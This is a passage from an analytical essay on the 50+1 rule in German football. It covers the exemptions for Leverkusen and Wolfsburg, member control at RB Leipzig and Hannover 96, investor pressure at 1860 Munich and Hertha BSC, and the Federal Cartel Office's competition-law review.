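The law professor Wertenbruch argues in *Vor der Entscheidung des Bundeskartellamtes zur 50+1-Regel der Deutschen Fußball Liga (DFL)* that the Leverkusen and Wolfsburg exemptions are incompatible with EU competition law. Wertenbruch accepts the 50+1 rule's restriction on competition because the rule lets broad sections of the population join a club and help decide what happens to its professional team. But members have no such influence in the companies that Bayer and Volkswagen control.

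Much of the disagreement is about which aim of the rule matters most. Exempting Bayer is a sensible refinement if the rule exists to keep out speculators, because Bayer does not threaten that aim. But if the rule exists to give members control, a benefactor's good record does not justify an exemption, because the parent club's members still cannot outvote the benefactor. The league association needs the argument from members' control to defend the rule as a whole, so it is hard for the association to defend the exemptions as well.

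### Taking an exemption back

An exception written for trusted early backers is difficult to limit to them. If it names them, others can complain of unequal treatment, as Hannover 96 did. If it sets general conditions, anyone who meets them can apply, including investors its drafters didn't have in mind. And once a backer has spent money relying on an exemption, withdrawing it takes away something the backer regards as its own.

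The league association ran into this difficulty when it tried to settle the matter with the Federal Cartel Office. Bayer 04 Leverkusen's *Legal certainty for the 50+1 rule* describes a proposal to delete the exemption from the statutes but protect the existing position of the three clubs that had received it. The change needed a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes if all 36 clubs voted, so the three exempted clubs could not have blocked a stricter version alone. Their bargaining power came more from the threat of a lawsuit. The proposal would also have restored a closed list of beneficiaries, much like the one the tribunal had rejected in 2011, with Hoffenheim added.

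In March 2023 the league association offered conditions that would have made the exempted clubs more like the others. According to the Federal Cartel Office's *DFL offers commitments in the 50+1 proceeding*, the former parent clubs would have appointed members to the companies' decision-making bodies. They could also have vetoed changes to the club's crest, large cuts in standing room and voluntary withdrawal from the league. The exempted clubs would also have paid compensation. These vetoes are ordinary consent rights, except that the club's members would have held them against a controlling investor. They would have protected the club's identity, but the investor would still have chosen the managers and set the budget.

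The Federal Cartel Office has since taken the view that the exemptions cannot last, as Clifford Chance reported in 2025. Get Football News Germany's *DFL and quartet of German football clubs issued homework in latest 50+1* describes the changes the office demanded at Leverkusen and Wolfsburg in August 2026. Bayer replied on 12 August that the assessment was not legally binding and that it was keeping all its options open to protect the rights and interests of the company and its shareholders, but that its main aim was a fair and lasting solution through dialogue. The football club, Bayer 04 Leverkusen, was more conciliatory in *Bayer 04 responds to Bundeskartellamt statement* (2026). It saw "a number of promising avenues" but wanted any solution to take account of "historically established structures".

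Bien and Becker expect that exemption holders may sue if the league takes their rights away. If Bayer lost, it could stay in football by handing over a majority of the votes and keeping nearly all of the capital under the 50+1 rule, as investors at other clubs do. But it would then be funding a team whose managers it could no longer dismiss, and the parent club would have to consider how long that funding would last.

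## RB Leipzig and Hannover 96: formal compliance without member control

Bayer and Volkswagen control their teams because the league association exempted them from the 50+1 rule. RB Leipzig and Hannover 96 have no exemption. Their parent clubs hold the votes the rule requires, but the members still lacked control. Leipzig's parent club admits almost no outsiders as voting members. Hannover's has many thousands of members, but in 2023 it could not enforce its instruction to the man who cast its vote.

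### A club with 23 voting members

The Austrian drinks company Red Bull founded RB Leipzig in 2009, according to AP's *German regulator pushes for more fan control of soccer clubs*. A new German club normally starts in the lowest local league and needs many years to climb. Red Bull skipped most of that by taking over the fifth-tier place of SSV Markranstädt, a small club just outside Leipzig. The DFB does not normally let clubs carry a sponsor's name, so Red Bull chose the name RasenBallsport, or "lawn ball sport", which has the company's initials. The team reached the second division in 2014 and the Bundesliga in 2016.

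Section 8 does not apply three levels below the second division, where Red Bull acquired its place. By the time the league association first had to decide on a licence, RB Leipzig had qualified by winning promotions on the pitch, like any other club.

The parent club started with seven members, the minimum for registering an association in Germany, and all of them were close to Red Bull. Anyone else who wanted to join had to pay a €100 admission fee and €800 a year, many times what other clubs charged. The club's board could also reject any applicant without giving a reason. Since the existing members choose the club's leadership, directly or through another body, they also control who may join.

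In June 2025 RB Leipzig's parent club had 23 voting members, all employees of the Red Bull group or people closely connected to it, according to Clifford Chance. It also had more than 1,000 supporting members, who pay a subscription but have no vote. Bayern Munich's parent club, by comparison, has more than 400,000 members. Twelve of Leipzig's voting members can win an ordinary vote even when all 23 attend, and the parent club holds a majority of the votes in the company that runs the team.

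If RB Leipzig gave its supporting members a vote, the 23 current voting members would make up about 2% of the electorate. Control would pass from people close to Red Bull to the fans, even though Red Bull would still own 99% of the company and the parent club would still hold 50% plus one of the votes.

Section 8's independence test covers only a legal right to control the parent club, which Red Bull does not need. An employer does not have to order employees to vote in its interest if they already agree with it or fear the consequences of voting against it. A parent club can therefore pass the test even when all its voters have a personal reason to support the investor.

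### What the league association accepted in 2014

When RB Leipzig won promotion to the second division in spring 2014, the league association attached three conditions to the club's licence. RB Leipzig had to replace its crest, which looked too much like Red Bull's logo, and make its leadership independent of the company. It also had to lower its membership fees and open itself to new members.

RB Leipzig appealed, and the two sides settled in May. The club redesigned its crest and promised that people independent of Red Bull would hold a majority in its governing bodies. It did not have to give ordinary fans a vote. That summer it began offering supporting memberships at €70 to €1,000 a year, so it could say that anyone was free to join. The number of supporting members rose from about 750 in March 2023 to more than 1,000 two years later, while the number of voting members stayed at 23.

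The settlement set rules for who sat on the governing bodies, but voters tied to Red Bull still chose those people. An independent director who opposed the company could expect to lose the seat at the next opportunity. Open membership would have dealt with this, but the league association gave up that condition.

The league association had some reasons to compromise. A refusal would have kept out a team that had earned promotion, and the club would probably have gone to court. German associations are also generally free to choose their members, and section 8 contains no express duty to admit fans. But the compromise was a bad one for the association, because every later licence made it harder to argue that the structure broke the rule.

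Little has changed at the club since. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kartellamt hält 50+1 für zulässig* reported that it still had 23 voting members in August 2026, when the Federal Cartel Office called for open access to voting membership at every club. RB Leipzig replied that it was in constant, good contact with the league and would approach the next steps calmly and constructively. On 1 December, Die Sachsen News' *RB Leipzig warnt vor übereilter 50+1-Reform* reported that the club was warning against adopting the office's points quickly.

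Two days later, 30 of the 36 clubs voted to affirm the 50+1 rule as a central principle of professional football. RB Leipzig abstained. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *50+1-Problematik* reports that the club said it supported the rule but wanted it to be developed further on the basis of its "proven aims", not only the aim of participation that the Federal Cartel Office had formulated.

This defence has some basis in the rule's history. The concerns that led the DFB to adopt the rule can all be addressed without giving thousands of fans a vote. Red Bull has also stayed since 2009 and paid for a team that plays at the top of the Bundesliga, in a part of Germany with few top-division clubs.

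But an electorate of 23 people close to Red Bull does not protect the older aims either. If Red Bull lost interest, or started to run the team purely as advertising, the parent club would have the votes to resist, but its members would be unlikely to use them. The DFB also feared that matches would become contests between industrial groups, and a team that a drinks company founded, named and financed is close to what it feared. RB Leipzig can fairly object that the league association never wrote open membership into the statutes. Its appeal to the rule's other aims is much weaker, because those aims also depend on a parent club that can disagree with its investor.

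### Hannover's chain of companies

At Hannover 96, the investors and the members actually disagreed. The members had a majority in their own club, but the difficulty lay in the companies between the club and the team. The table is based on the description in *II ZR 71/23* (2024), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof).

| Organization | What it does | Who stands behind it |
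|---|---|---|
| Hannover 96 e.V. | Parent club | Its members |
| Hannover 96 Management GmbH | General partner, which manages the company below | The parent club, as sole shareholder |
| Hannover 96 GmbH & Co. KGaA | Runs the professional team | Sales & Service, as sole limited shareholder |
| Hannover 96 Sales & Service GmbH & Co. KG | Holds the investors' stake | Mostly a company that Martin Kind owned |

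Kind made his money in hearing aids and was president of the parent club for most of the two decades before 2019. He was also managing director of the general partner, so he ran the team's company on behalf of the parent club while leading the investors who had provided its capital.

The 50+1 rule allows this division in a KGaA, the form of partnership Borussia Dortmund also uses. Hannover's parent club held all the votes in the general partner, which looks much safer than a bare majority.

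As sole shareholder, the club could also give the managing director binding instructions. The law firm Bird & Bird writes that the league association treated this right to instruct Kind as the key factor when it assessed the parent club's position.

The parent club could tell Kind what to do but could not easily replace him if he refused. Under the general partner's articles, a four-member supervisory board appointed and removed its managing directors. The parent club sent two members, and the supervisory board of the KGaA chose the other two. Shareholders elect at least part of a KGaA's supervisory board, and here the only limited shareholder was Sales & Service. The investors' side could therefore expect two votes out of four, enough to block Kind's removal.

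### The refused exemption and the contract of 2019

Kind had first tried to gain control openly, through the benefactor exemption, but in 2018 the league association's executive committee did not consider his support substantial enough. In March 2019 the parent club's members elected opponents of his takeover to lead the club. From then on the parent club and the managing director of its subsidiary opposed each other.

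On 23 August 2019 the parent club, the KGaA and Sales & Service signed the Hannover 96 contract ("Hannover-96-Vertrag"). The club promised not to change the general partner's articles without prior written consent from Sales & Service. The contract described the investors' say, through the supervisory board, in appointing and removing the managing director as an essential part of the agreement.

This was a consent right, and it blocked the obvious way for the parent club to bypass the supervisory board. A sole shareholder can normally amend its company's articles whenever it likes, so without the contract the club could have abolished the four-person board and dismissed Kind the same day.

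The investors understandably wanted such protection. They supplied the limited capital of the company that ran the team, and a newly elected club leadership might otherwise have suddenly replaced its management. But the parent club's votes in the general partner were valuable because they let it decide who would run the general partner, and the club gave up half of that decision even though it kept every vote.

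The parent club tried to override this arrangement on 25 July 2022, when its representatives held an extraordinary shareholders' meeting of the general partner and dismissed Kind with immediate effect for good cause. They stated openly that their resolution departed from the articles, which gave this decision to the supervisory board. Kind sued. The regional court in Hannover declared the dismissal void that October, and the appeal court in Celle upheld the judgment in April 2023. Kind was therefore still managing director when the clubs voted on the league's highly disputed business plan.

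### The secret ballot of December 2023

The league association wanted to put its media rights into a subsidiary and sell an investor up to 8% of the income for 20 years. It hoped to raise as much as €1 billion, mainly to market the league abroad and build up its digital business. A larger version of the plan had failed in May 2023 with only 20 votes in favour.

The clubs voted on the new plan in a secret ballot on 11 December 2023. It needed a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, and it got exactly 24. Ten clubs voted against it and two abstained.

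Hannover's parent club had instructed Kind to vote no. If he followed the instruction, his vote was one of the ten against and the plan passed properly. If he voted yes, the correct result would have been 23 votes to 11 and the plan would have failed. Kind had publicly supported the idea of an investor, so the parent club had good reason to worry.

Nobody could find out how Kind had voted, because the ballot papers did not identify the clubs. Some other clubs announced their votes, and many fans and journalists concluded by elimination that Kind must have voted yes. This is plausible, but nobody could check the other clubs' statements either. Kind did not disclose his vote, citing the secrecy of the ballot.

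The league association knew about the instruction before the vote but, according to Bird & Bird, took no steps to verify that Kind complied. Clifford Chance adds that nobody discussed what should happen if a representative voted against a parent club's instruction. The league association had thus accepted Hannover's structure largely because the parent club had the right to instruct Kind, and then held a vote in which the club could not tell whether he had followed its instruction.

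The league had a legal argument for treating the result as valid. The company that holds the licence is the member of the league association, and at Hannover the general partner's managing director represents that company. Under German company law, a managing director is bound by internal instructions, but these do not normally limit the director's power to act for the company in dealings with outsiders. If a director signs a contract against the shareholder's wishes, the contract usually stands and the shareholder must seek redress from the director. On this reasoning, Kind's vote counted even if it went against the parent club's instructions.

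The argument has a gap, because German courts make an exception where the other side knows that a representative is abusing their power, or where the abuse is obvious. The league association knew what the parent club wanted, and it didn't know how Kind had voted only because it had chosen a secret ballot. That makes it hard to defend the result on the ground that nobody can prove a breach.

A secret ballot usually protects people who vote on their own behalf. It lets an employee vote on a strike without fear of the employer, or a club member oppose the president without losing friends. When someone votes as a representative, as Kind did, secrecy protects them from the people they represent, which is why parliaments mostly vote in the open.

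The league association could have kept votes secret from larger clubs and angry fans, who might put pressure on clubs' representatives, without hiding a vote from the club that had ordered it. It could have kept a confidential record for each parent club to inspect, or accepted Hannover's vote directly from an officer of the parent club.

The parent club had no way to detect whether Kind disobeyed its instruction, and in December 2023 it also had no quick way to punish him if he did. The usual penalty for a managing director who ignores instructions is dismissal, and two courts had just told the club that its attempt to dismiss Kind was void.

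### The deal collapses

Fans across Germany protested against the plan in the following weeks. They interrupted matches by throwing tennis balls, chocolate coins and other objects onto the pitch, sometimes for so long that referees considered abandoning the matches. Because Kind's vote was in doubt, the protesters could also argue that the plan might never have had its majority, whatever the merits of private investment.

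Some protests targeted Kind personally. According to a DFB appeal ruling, Hannover's supporters stopped a match in Hamburg for about a minute by throwing bouncy balls. They then held up three banners, each roughly three metres by four, showing the faces of Kind and two executives of possible investors behind crosshairs. The DFB's sports court fined the club €30,000.

Several clubs called for a second vote, and the investment firm Blackstone withdrew, leaving CVC as the only remaining bidder. The league association's executive committee ended the process on 21 February 2024. The 50+1 rule contributed little to this outcome, because no authority had annulled the vote. Fans stopped the sale by disrupting matches, which they could do whether or not they were club members.

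### The 2024 ruling on Kind's dismissal

The Federal Court of Justice reversed both lower courts on 16 July 2024 and held that Kind's dismissal was effective. The parent club had passed the resolution to dismiss him almost two years earlier.

The appeal court in Celle had relied on the combination of two breaches. The parent club had ignored the articles, which gave the decision to the supervisory board, and had broken its promise to Sales & Service. The court thought that making the investors sue separately over the contract would be a needless formality. It also worried that a breach would otherwise have no consequences inside the company, since the parent club was the only shareholder. Because the club had acted knowingly, the court considered the resolution contrary to good morals.

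The Bundesgerichtshof distinguished sharply between the contract and the company. A shareholders' resolution is void only in narrow cases, for example if it violates the basic structure of this type of company. A resolution that breaches the articles is merely contestable, as the law firm Meyer-Köring explains in *Dismissal of Martin Kind*. German law lets shareholders dismiss managing directors unless the articles provide otherwise, so a shareholder who does this does not violate the basic structure, even if the articles have assigned that power to someone else.

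In practice, only shareholders can contest the resolution. The general partner's sole shareholder was the parent club, which was not going to challenge its own decision. Neither Kind's position as managing director nor his indirect stake in the KGaA gave him the right to contest it. The judges accepted the consequence that had troubled the appeal court, holding that no principle of law requires every breach of a company's articles to have a penalty under company law.

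The contract did not help Kind either. It bound its signatories, and Sales & Service could bring a claim against the parent club for breaking it. But breaking a promise about how to vote does not invalidate the vote. Nor was it immoral for the club to break the promise knowingly, because immorality requires something worse than a deliberate breach of contract. The court pointed out that the club could have amended the articles outright and accepted the contractual consequences.

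The 50+1 rule contributed indirectly to this result. With even one share in the general partner, Sales & Service could probably have contested the dismissal, as a shareholder, for breaching the articles. Because the rule keeps investors out of that company, they had to rely on a contract, which gave them weaker protection.

Another passage may matter more in the long run. Kind's lawyers argued that the dismissal shifted the balance of power and left the company without a managing director, and that a supervisory board split two against two might be unable to appoint a new one. The court replied that the shareholders' meeting can step in if the responsible board cannot act. In a deadlock, the parent club may therefore be able to appoint a managing director as well as dismiss one.

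The judges did not decide whether the club had good cause to dismiss Kind, or whether the contract's consent requirement applied to such a dismissal. They also did not decide what would happen if the club repeatedly took decisions that the articles reserve for the supervisory board, so a parent club that regularly tried to run the company this way might lose in court.

The investors can reasonably complain that the parent club knowingly signed a contract and then broke it. The club can reply that the 50+1 rule would be worthless if a parent club could sign away the power to dismiss the person who runs its team. Both are right, and the court's solution leaves the decision with the members but exposes the club to a claim for breach of contract. The potential size of that claim will matter, because a club with little money may not dare to use a power it has to pay for.

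The judgment came seven months after the ballot, too late to affect it. It also left the investors' capital in place, and Kind moved from managing director to a supervisory board. The conflict over who manages the team continued, and the Celle court soon had to address it again. Wertenbruch (2025) asks in the subtitle of *Beschluss des OLG Celle im Geschäftsführungsstreit bei der Hannover 96* whether the parent club now has carte blanche.

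## 1860 Munich and Hertha BSC: investor pressure without a majority of votes

Hannover's parent club risked a claim for damages when it used its power against its investors. TSV 1860 Munich and Hertha BSC risked more, because their teams depended on an investor's money from one season to the next. At both clubs, an outside investor owned well over half of the capital while the parent club kept control of the votes.

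### Shares and loans at 1860 Munich

1860 Munich won the German championship in 1966 and has not played in the Bundesliga since 2004. The club once co-owned the Allianz Arena with Bayern Munich but sold its share for €11 million to cover running costs (McFadyean, 2026, *1860 Munich Investor Conflict Spells License Trouble And Relegation To 4th Tier*). By 2011, mismanagement and the cost of playing in the stadium had brought the club close to bankruptcy, according to Fussballstadt's *1860 München*.

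The Jordanian businessman Hasan Ismaik rescued 1860 Munich in 2011. He paid €18 million for 60% of the capital but received only 49% of the votes. The two sides were still settling the terms a few days before the licensing deadline, and DPA's *Rettung naht 1860 München mit Investor einig* mentions a creditor who had been refusing to write off 40% of a €1.75 million loan. Ismaik's own announcement, PR Newswire's *Hasan Abdullah Mohamed Ismaik Acquires Major Stake in Professional German Football Club* (2011), lists promotion to the Bundesliga within three years as an aim.

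The team never got there, and it kept losing money. Ismaik covered much of the shortfall with loans, and the press estimated that he had spent €60 million or more in total by 2017. The loans gave him a kind of influence that his shares did not, because a lender can ask for repayment or decline to lend again next year, while a company keeps the money an investor has paid it for shares. A club that cannot balance its budget has to consider the lender's wishes when setting it.

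Ismaik soon wanted to influence staffing as well. In early 2013 he quarrelled with the club's president, Dieter Schneider, over budgets and strategy, and wanted to bring in Sven-Göran Eriksson, a former England manager, as coach. The club gave way and announced that Eriksson would join the coaching staff alongside the head coach, Alexander Schmidt, but Eriksson then declined. Schneider left office the same year, and Ismaik liked later appointments better. In spring 2017 Ian Ayre, previously Liverpool's chief executive, took over the management with Ismaik's backing.

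### The unpaid licence of 2017

That season 1860 had one of the most expensive squads in the second division but finished third from bottom, and it lost a play-off to Jahn Regensburg on 30 May. Ayre and the president, Peter Cassalette, both resigned, and the club had until that Friday to show that it could pay for a season in the third division. Reports of the sum needed range from €5 million to €10 million. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Rainer Koch, a vice-president of the DFB, had said publicly that the club could not get a licence without further payments from Ismaik.

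Ismaik refused. He said he had looked for a solution until the last minute but his "justified demands" had "fallen on deaf ears", according to FourFourTwo's *1860 Munich face another relegation over unpaid 3. Liga license fee*. The club dropped two divisions, into the regional fourth tier. A few days later Ismaik said he was preparing a lawsuit against the 50+1 rule.

The rule worked as written. Ismaik could not outvote the parent club, put his own people in charge of it or sell the team to someone else. But nothing in section 8 obliges an investor to keep paying, and few people would buy shares that came with an unlimited duty to cover losses. Ismaik's refusal also hurt him, because he now owned 60% of a fourth-division team, but taking that loss made any later threat to withhold money much more believable.

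### The insolvency of 2026

1860 returned to the third division in 2018 and stayed there for eight seasons, still dependent on Ismaik. McFadyean describes how Ismaik habitually held out until the last moment before paying. The licensing procedure made this easier because the club needs cash by a fixed date each year and, at the last moment, has no time to look elsewhere.

Members could keep Ismaik from controlling the club, but they could not make him leave. In 2025 he said he wanted to sell and that any buyer would need €200 million to €300 million to succeed, according to Get Football News Germany's *1860 Munich's Hasan Ismaik wants to sell his shares in the club*, which cites an asking price of about €25 million. In July the club announced that a Swiss family holding company had bought his shares and that all debts had been waived. Later that month Ismaik told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*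 that he had not sold.

The following June, 1860 missed another deadline, this time for only €2.7 million. The club blamed Ismaik and his companies for breaking a funding commitment. Ismaik replied that he had made concessions and that the club's structure did not allow it to break even, according to DPA's *Ex-Bundesliga champions 1860 Munich drop into fourth tier* (2026). LAOLA1's *Fix* (2026) reports that he had terminated a loan after negotiations with the parent club failed. He reportedly provided guarantees after the deadline, but the DFB's federal court rejected the club's appeal on 8 July.

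Even if Ismaik's commitment was legally binding, it was little use to the club that week. A court might award damages years later, but the DFB required proof of funds on a Wednesday in June. The club also could not easily find the €2.7 million elsewhere. A donor would have been supporting a business in which Ismaik owned 60% of the capital, and a lender would have been lending to a company that could not pay its bills.

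The missing sum was small compared with what the club lost. Its main sponsor, an insurer that had reportedly put in €15 million over ten years, withdrew. McFadyean writes that half of the squad earned more than €500,000 a year in a division where the average salary is €24,000. On 25 June the club announced that it had filed for insolvency for the company that ran the team. The proceedings did not include the parent club or its amateur sports.

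For a while 1860 could not use its lion crest because Ismaik's merchandising company had rights to it. The club registered an older crest for the new season, as Footy Headlines' *1860 München Forced To Use Historic FA Crest* (2026) reported in July. Section 8 regulates marketing companies that sign contracts for clubs in the top two divisions, but 1860 had not played in either since 2017.

The insolvency left the parent club more independent than it had been since 2011. According to Kurvenhelden's *TSV 1860 München* (2026), a fan blog that welcomes the change, the club bought back its name and crest from the administrator, and a new company now runs the team. Ismaik's shares in the old company are probably worth very little, because shareholders come after creditors. He accuses the club of accepting insolvency to force him out, while the club says it could not have met his demands.

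The order of events suggests how much Ismaik's money had mattered. Corcoran reports in *TSV 1860 München cut ties with long-term investor Hamsa Ismaik* that the club failed to get its licence on 3 June and terminated its cooperation agreement with him on 4 June. Fans had been demanding a break for years, but the club made it only once the licence was gone and Ismaik had much less left to threaten it with. Ismaik disputes the termination, so the courts may yet decide that the club had no right to end the agreement.

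### Hertha BSC and €374 million

Hertha BSC, Berlin's largest football club, had the opposite difficulty. Its investor paid large sums early on and then found he had little say in how the club spent the money.

Lars Windhorst, a German financier, began buying into Hertha through his company Tennor in June 2019. He paid about €125 million for 37.5% of the capital and roughly €100 million more that autumn. In 2020 he agreed to invest another €150 million, although some instalments came late. In total he invested €374 million for 64.7% of the company that runs the team, about twenty times what Ismaik had paid for a similar share of 1860 Munich.

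The company is a KGaA, and its general partner belongs entirely to the parent club. Windhorst could therefore nominate members of the supervisory board but could not appoint the company's managers. One of his nominees, the former Germany coach Jürgen Klinsmann, moved from the supervisory board to become Hertha's head coach in November 2019. In the next transfer window, the club spent more on players than any other in the world. Klinsmann resigned after ten weeks, complaining that the management did not trust him. Hertha finished tenth that season, then fourteenth, then sixteenth, and was relegated to the second division in 2023.

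By March 2022 Windhorst was publicly calling for Hertha's president, Werner Gegenbauer, to leave office. Windhorst had no vote on this, since the members of the parent club elect the president. Gegenbauer resigned in May, shortly before a members' meeting that was due to vote on removing him.

In September the *Financial Times* reported that an Israeli firm, Shibumi Strategy, had sued Windhorst and Tennor in Tel Aviv over unpaid fees. Shibumi claimed they had hired it to force Gegenbauer out by covertly turning opinion at the club against him, partly through fake online accounts. Windhorst's side rejected the allegations. Shibumi then withdrew the lawsuit, so no court ruled on its claims.

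The court papers show that Shibumi claimed to have run such a campaign, but not that it changed any member's mind. Gegenbauer had many genuine opponents after three years of expensive failure. In June 2022 the members elected Kay Bernstein, a former leader of Hertha's hardcore fans, which was a disappointing result if the aim was a friendlier president. After the newspaper's report, Windhorst said he saw no basis for working with Bernstein and offered to sell the club his shares for the €374 million he had paid, which Hertha had no hope of raising.

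Section 8's independence test does not cover a campaign of this kind, because someone who secretly pays for hostile articles about the president has no legal control over the parent club. Banning investors from taking sides would also be wrong, because members may want to know what the largest shareholder thinks. Requiring disclosure of any money spent on influencing club elections would be more sensible. Low turnout also makes it easier for a campaign to change the result. Hertha had about 40,000 members in 2022, but only around 3,000 voted in the presidential election, so swaying a few hundred of them could have decided a close contest. Persuading that many people is still much harder than persuading Leipzig's 23 voting members.

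### From Windhorst to 777 Partners

777 Partners, a Miami investment firm that was buying football clubs on several continents, took over Windhorst's stake in March 2023. It promised Hertha up to €100 million in new money and came to hold 78.8% of the capital. The league association objected to parts of the contract under the 50+1 rule, and Hertha and 777 Partners revised it before the club received its next licence. The rule therefore had some effect on what an investor could obtain by contract, at least when a club urgently needed the association's approval.

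The licensing check did not protect Hertha from its new investor's troubles. In May 2024 a London asset manager, Leadenhall Capital Partners, sued 777 in New York, alleging that 777 had borrowed against assets it did not own or had already pledged to others. 777's main lender, the American insurance group A-CAP, took control of its football holdings. US prosecutors charged 777's co-founder Josh Wander with fraud in October 2025. He denies the charges.

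This came close to the DFB's old worry about bankrupt investors. A-CAP, an insurer that had never chosen to invest in Hertha, gained power over most of Hertha's capital, but neither A-CAP nor any buyer it found for the shares could dismiss Hertha's managers or sell the team. Hertha still had to manage without any money 777 had promised but not yet paid.

### Paying without a say

Ismaik and Windhorst both complained that they had paid for other people's mismanagement and had no power to correct it. The facts partly support them. 1860 Munich was badly run before Ismaik arrived, and Hertha spent one of the largest investments in German football history and ended up in a lower division. The officials responsible answered to the members, who had not supplied the money and might judge a president by different standards than an investor would.

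But both men knew the terms when they bought. A share without control should cost less for that reason, and if Windhorst paid too much, that was his own mistake. Their records also give little reason to think that the clubs would have done better under them. 1860 was relegated in 2017 under an executive whom Ismaik had supported, and Klinsmann was Windhorst's choice at Hertha. An investor can also protect itself without taking control, for example by making instalments conditional on audited accounts or a limit on wages.

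Such conditions bring back the problem at 1860, however. Windhorst had already paid most of his money when he fell out with Hertha, so the club could refuse him, and he turned to its internal politics. Ismaik could wait, because 1860 needed new money each year. Letting investors stop their payments protects them against bad management but leaves the club exposed to pressure from them.

### What it costs to say no

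The parent club at 1860 had the right to refuse Ismaik's demands every year, but each refusal put the licence at risk. An organization in that position will use its veto only if giving in would be worse than losing the money. The investor can therefore get its way without winning a vote, and often without making an explicit threat.

How long an organization can refuse an investor's demands depends partly on its annual shortfall and its reserves. Suppose a club spends €20 million a year, earns €17 million and gets the other €3 million from its investor. With €1 million in reserve it can refuse the investor for four months, and with €6 million for two years. But if a licensing authority demands proof of funding for a whole season, a club with only €1 million in reserve fails the test on the first day, so it can't hold out for even those four months.

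An organization with a control cap therefore also needs some financial protection. It could keep a reserve large enough to last until it finds another backer, raise money by selling shares instead of taking loans that the lender can call in, or spread its borrowing so that no single funder can cause a default. The same applies to an AI developer whose investors also supply its cloud computing and chips, except that a cash reserve only helps if the developer can buy computing from someone else. For a football club, the cheapest protection is to spend less. 1860 could have lived within its income in the third division, but to stay independent this way, its members would probably have had to accept a weaker team and no realistic prospect of promotion.

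## The antitrust review of the 50+1 rule, 2018 to 2026

After Hasan Ismaik threatened a lawsuit in 2017 and Martin Kind campaigned for years at Hannover 96, the league association wanted an official opinion on the 50+1 rule before a judge gave one. In March 2018 its clubs voted to keep the rule and make it more legally secure. On 18 July its executive committee asked the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) to examine the rule. The committee also refused Kind an exemption that month. The review took more than eight years, according to the Bundesliga. It ended in August 2026, when the office approved the rule itself but criticized how the league association applies it.

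### An agreement among competitors

A club can decide on its own to keep a majority of its votes without breaching competition law, but an agreement among 36 competing clubs that all of them must do so may breach it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses, and decisions by associations of businesses, that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. German law contains a very similar ban. Football clubs count as businesses even if a non-profit association runs the team, because they sell tickets and broadcasting rights and bid against each other for players. Section 8 of the league association's statutes is therefore the kind of decision that Article 101 covers.

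Suppose every bakery in a city agrees never to sell an outsider more than half of its votes. Any one of them could adopt this policy alone, but adopting it together ensures that none of them will face a rival with a rich new owner, and that no outside investor can buy control of a bakery there. The clubs' 50+1 rule works in much the same way. According to Norton Rose Fulbright (2021), the Federal Cartel Office found that both German and EU competition law apply to the rule, and concluded that it restricts competition.

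That finding does not settle whether the rule is lawful. An agreement that violates Article 101 is void, and without section 8 the league association could no longer refuse a company a licence on the ground that an investor controlled it. Competition authorities can also fine the businesses involved.

Article 101 distinguishes restrictions by object from restrictions by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement that is harmful by its nature, such as a deal between rivals to fix prices, and nobody has to prove that prices actually rose. For a restriction by effect, a claimant or an authority has to show the harm, usually by comparing the market with how it would probably look without the agreement. For a long time the distinction mattered mainly for what had to be proved, but since 2023 it has also determined which defences a sports association can use.

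### The public-interest defence

The league association's most important defence comes from a case about lawyers. Jan Wouters, a Dutch advocate, wanted to practise in partnership with accountants, which the Dutch bar's rules did not allow. In 2002 the European Court of Justice agreed that the ban restricted competition, since a joint firm could have offered clients a wider range of services. The court still upheld the ban because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their duty to keep clients' secrets, and some loss of competition was unavoidable in doing so.

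Two long-distance swimmers, David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, raised the same question about sport. They had tested positive for the steroid nandrolone in 1999 and argued that the anti-doping rules under which they were banned violated competition law. In 2006 the court held that sporting rules are not automatically exempt from competition law. It then applied the reasoning from Wouters's case and ruled against the swimmers. A doping ban stops an athlete from earning a living, but fair contests need penalties, and the two men had not shown that these were excessive.

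Sports associations have relied on these two rulings ever since. Bird & Bird's *German Federal Cartel Office queries “50 + 1” rule* explains that a restriction can pursue an ethical or social aim as well as a sporting one, provided that it is necessary and proportionate. For the 50+1 rule, the league association has to name a legitimate aim, such as letting the public help decide how clubs are run. The rule must be suitable for that aim, so it has to give people some real influence, and it must not go further than necessary. If a milder rule, such as a member veto over a few important decisions, protected members equally well, the association would have to use that instead.

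The association also has to apply the rule consistently. Suppose it refuses a licence to a club that has sold control to an investor, arguing that members must control their club. The investor can point to Wolfsburg, which Volkswagen controls. The association would then have to explain why members' control is essential at one club but not at the other. If it cannot, a court may doubt that members' control was the real reason for the refusal.

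### The rulings of December 2023

On 21 December 2023 the European Court of Justice decided three sports cases, *European Superleague Company*, *International Skating Union* and *Royal Antwerp*. None concerned club ownership.

The first case arose when twelve leading football clubs tried to start their own European competition in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations, claimed the power to approve any such competition and to punish clubs and players who joined one without approval. The court held that this power restricted competition by object, because the federations had not tied it to transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. In the skating case, the International Skating Union had threatened speed skaters with bans, in some circumstances for life, if they raced in events it had not authorized. The court agreed with the European Commission that this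 also restricted competition by object.

*Royal Antwerp* was about quotas for locally trained players. UEFA requires clubs in its competitions to reserve eight places in a squad of 25 for players trained by the club itself or by another club in the same country, and Belgium had a similar rule. The judges left a Belgian court to decide whether these quotas restricted competition by object.

In all three cases, the court limited the defence from Wouters and Meca-Medina to restrictions by effect. An association whose rule restricts competition by object can no longer justify it by showing that it serves the public interest. It can still use the exemption in Article 101(3), but the conditions are different and mostly economic.

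| | Public-interest defence | Exemption in Article 101(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction by effect | Available | Available |
| Restriction by object | Not available | Available |
| What the association must show | A legitimate aim, and a rule that is suitable, necessary and consistently applied | Economic gains, a fair share of them for consumers, no unnecessary restrictions, and some remaining competition |

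The league association would struggle to meet the conditions in the right-hand column. A member's vote is valuable, but it isn't obviously an economic gain. The association could argue that the rule keeps tickets cheap and stadiums full, which benefits consumers, but the court expects convincing evidence, and the available studies provide little. If the 50+1 rule is a restriction by object, it is probably at serious risk of being found unlawful.

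### From the first opinion to the second

The Federal Cartel Office gave its first opinion in 2021, before these rulings. It considered the basic rule unproblematic and accepted two aims, to preserve the clubs' character as associations that the public can join and to keep sporting competition reasonably balanced. The office described the first aim as letting people take part in the Bundesliga "beyond their role as consumers", according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog.

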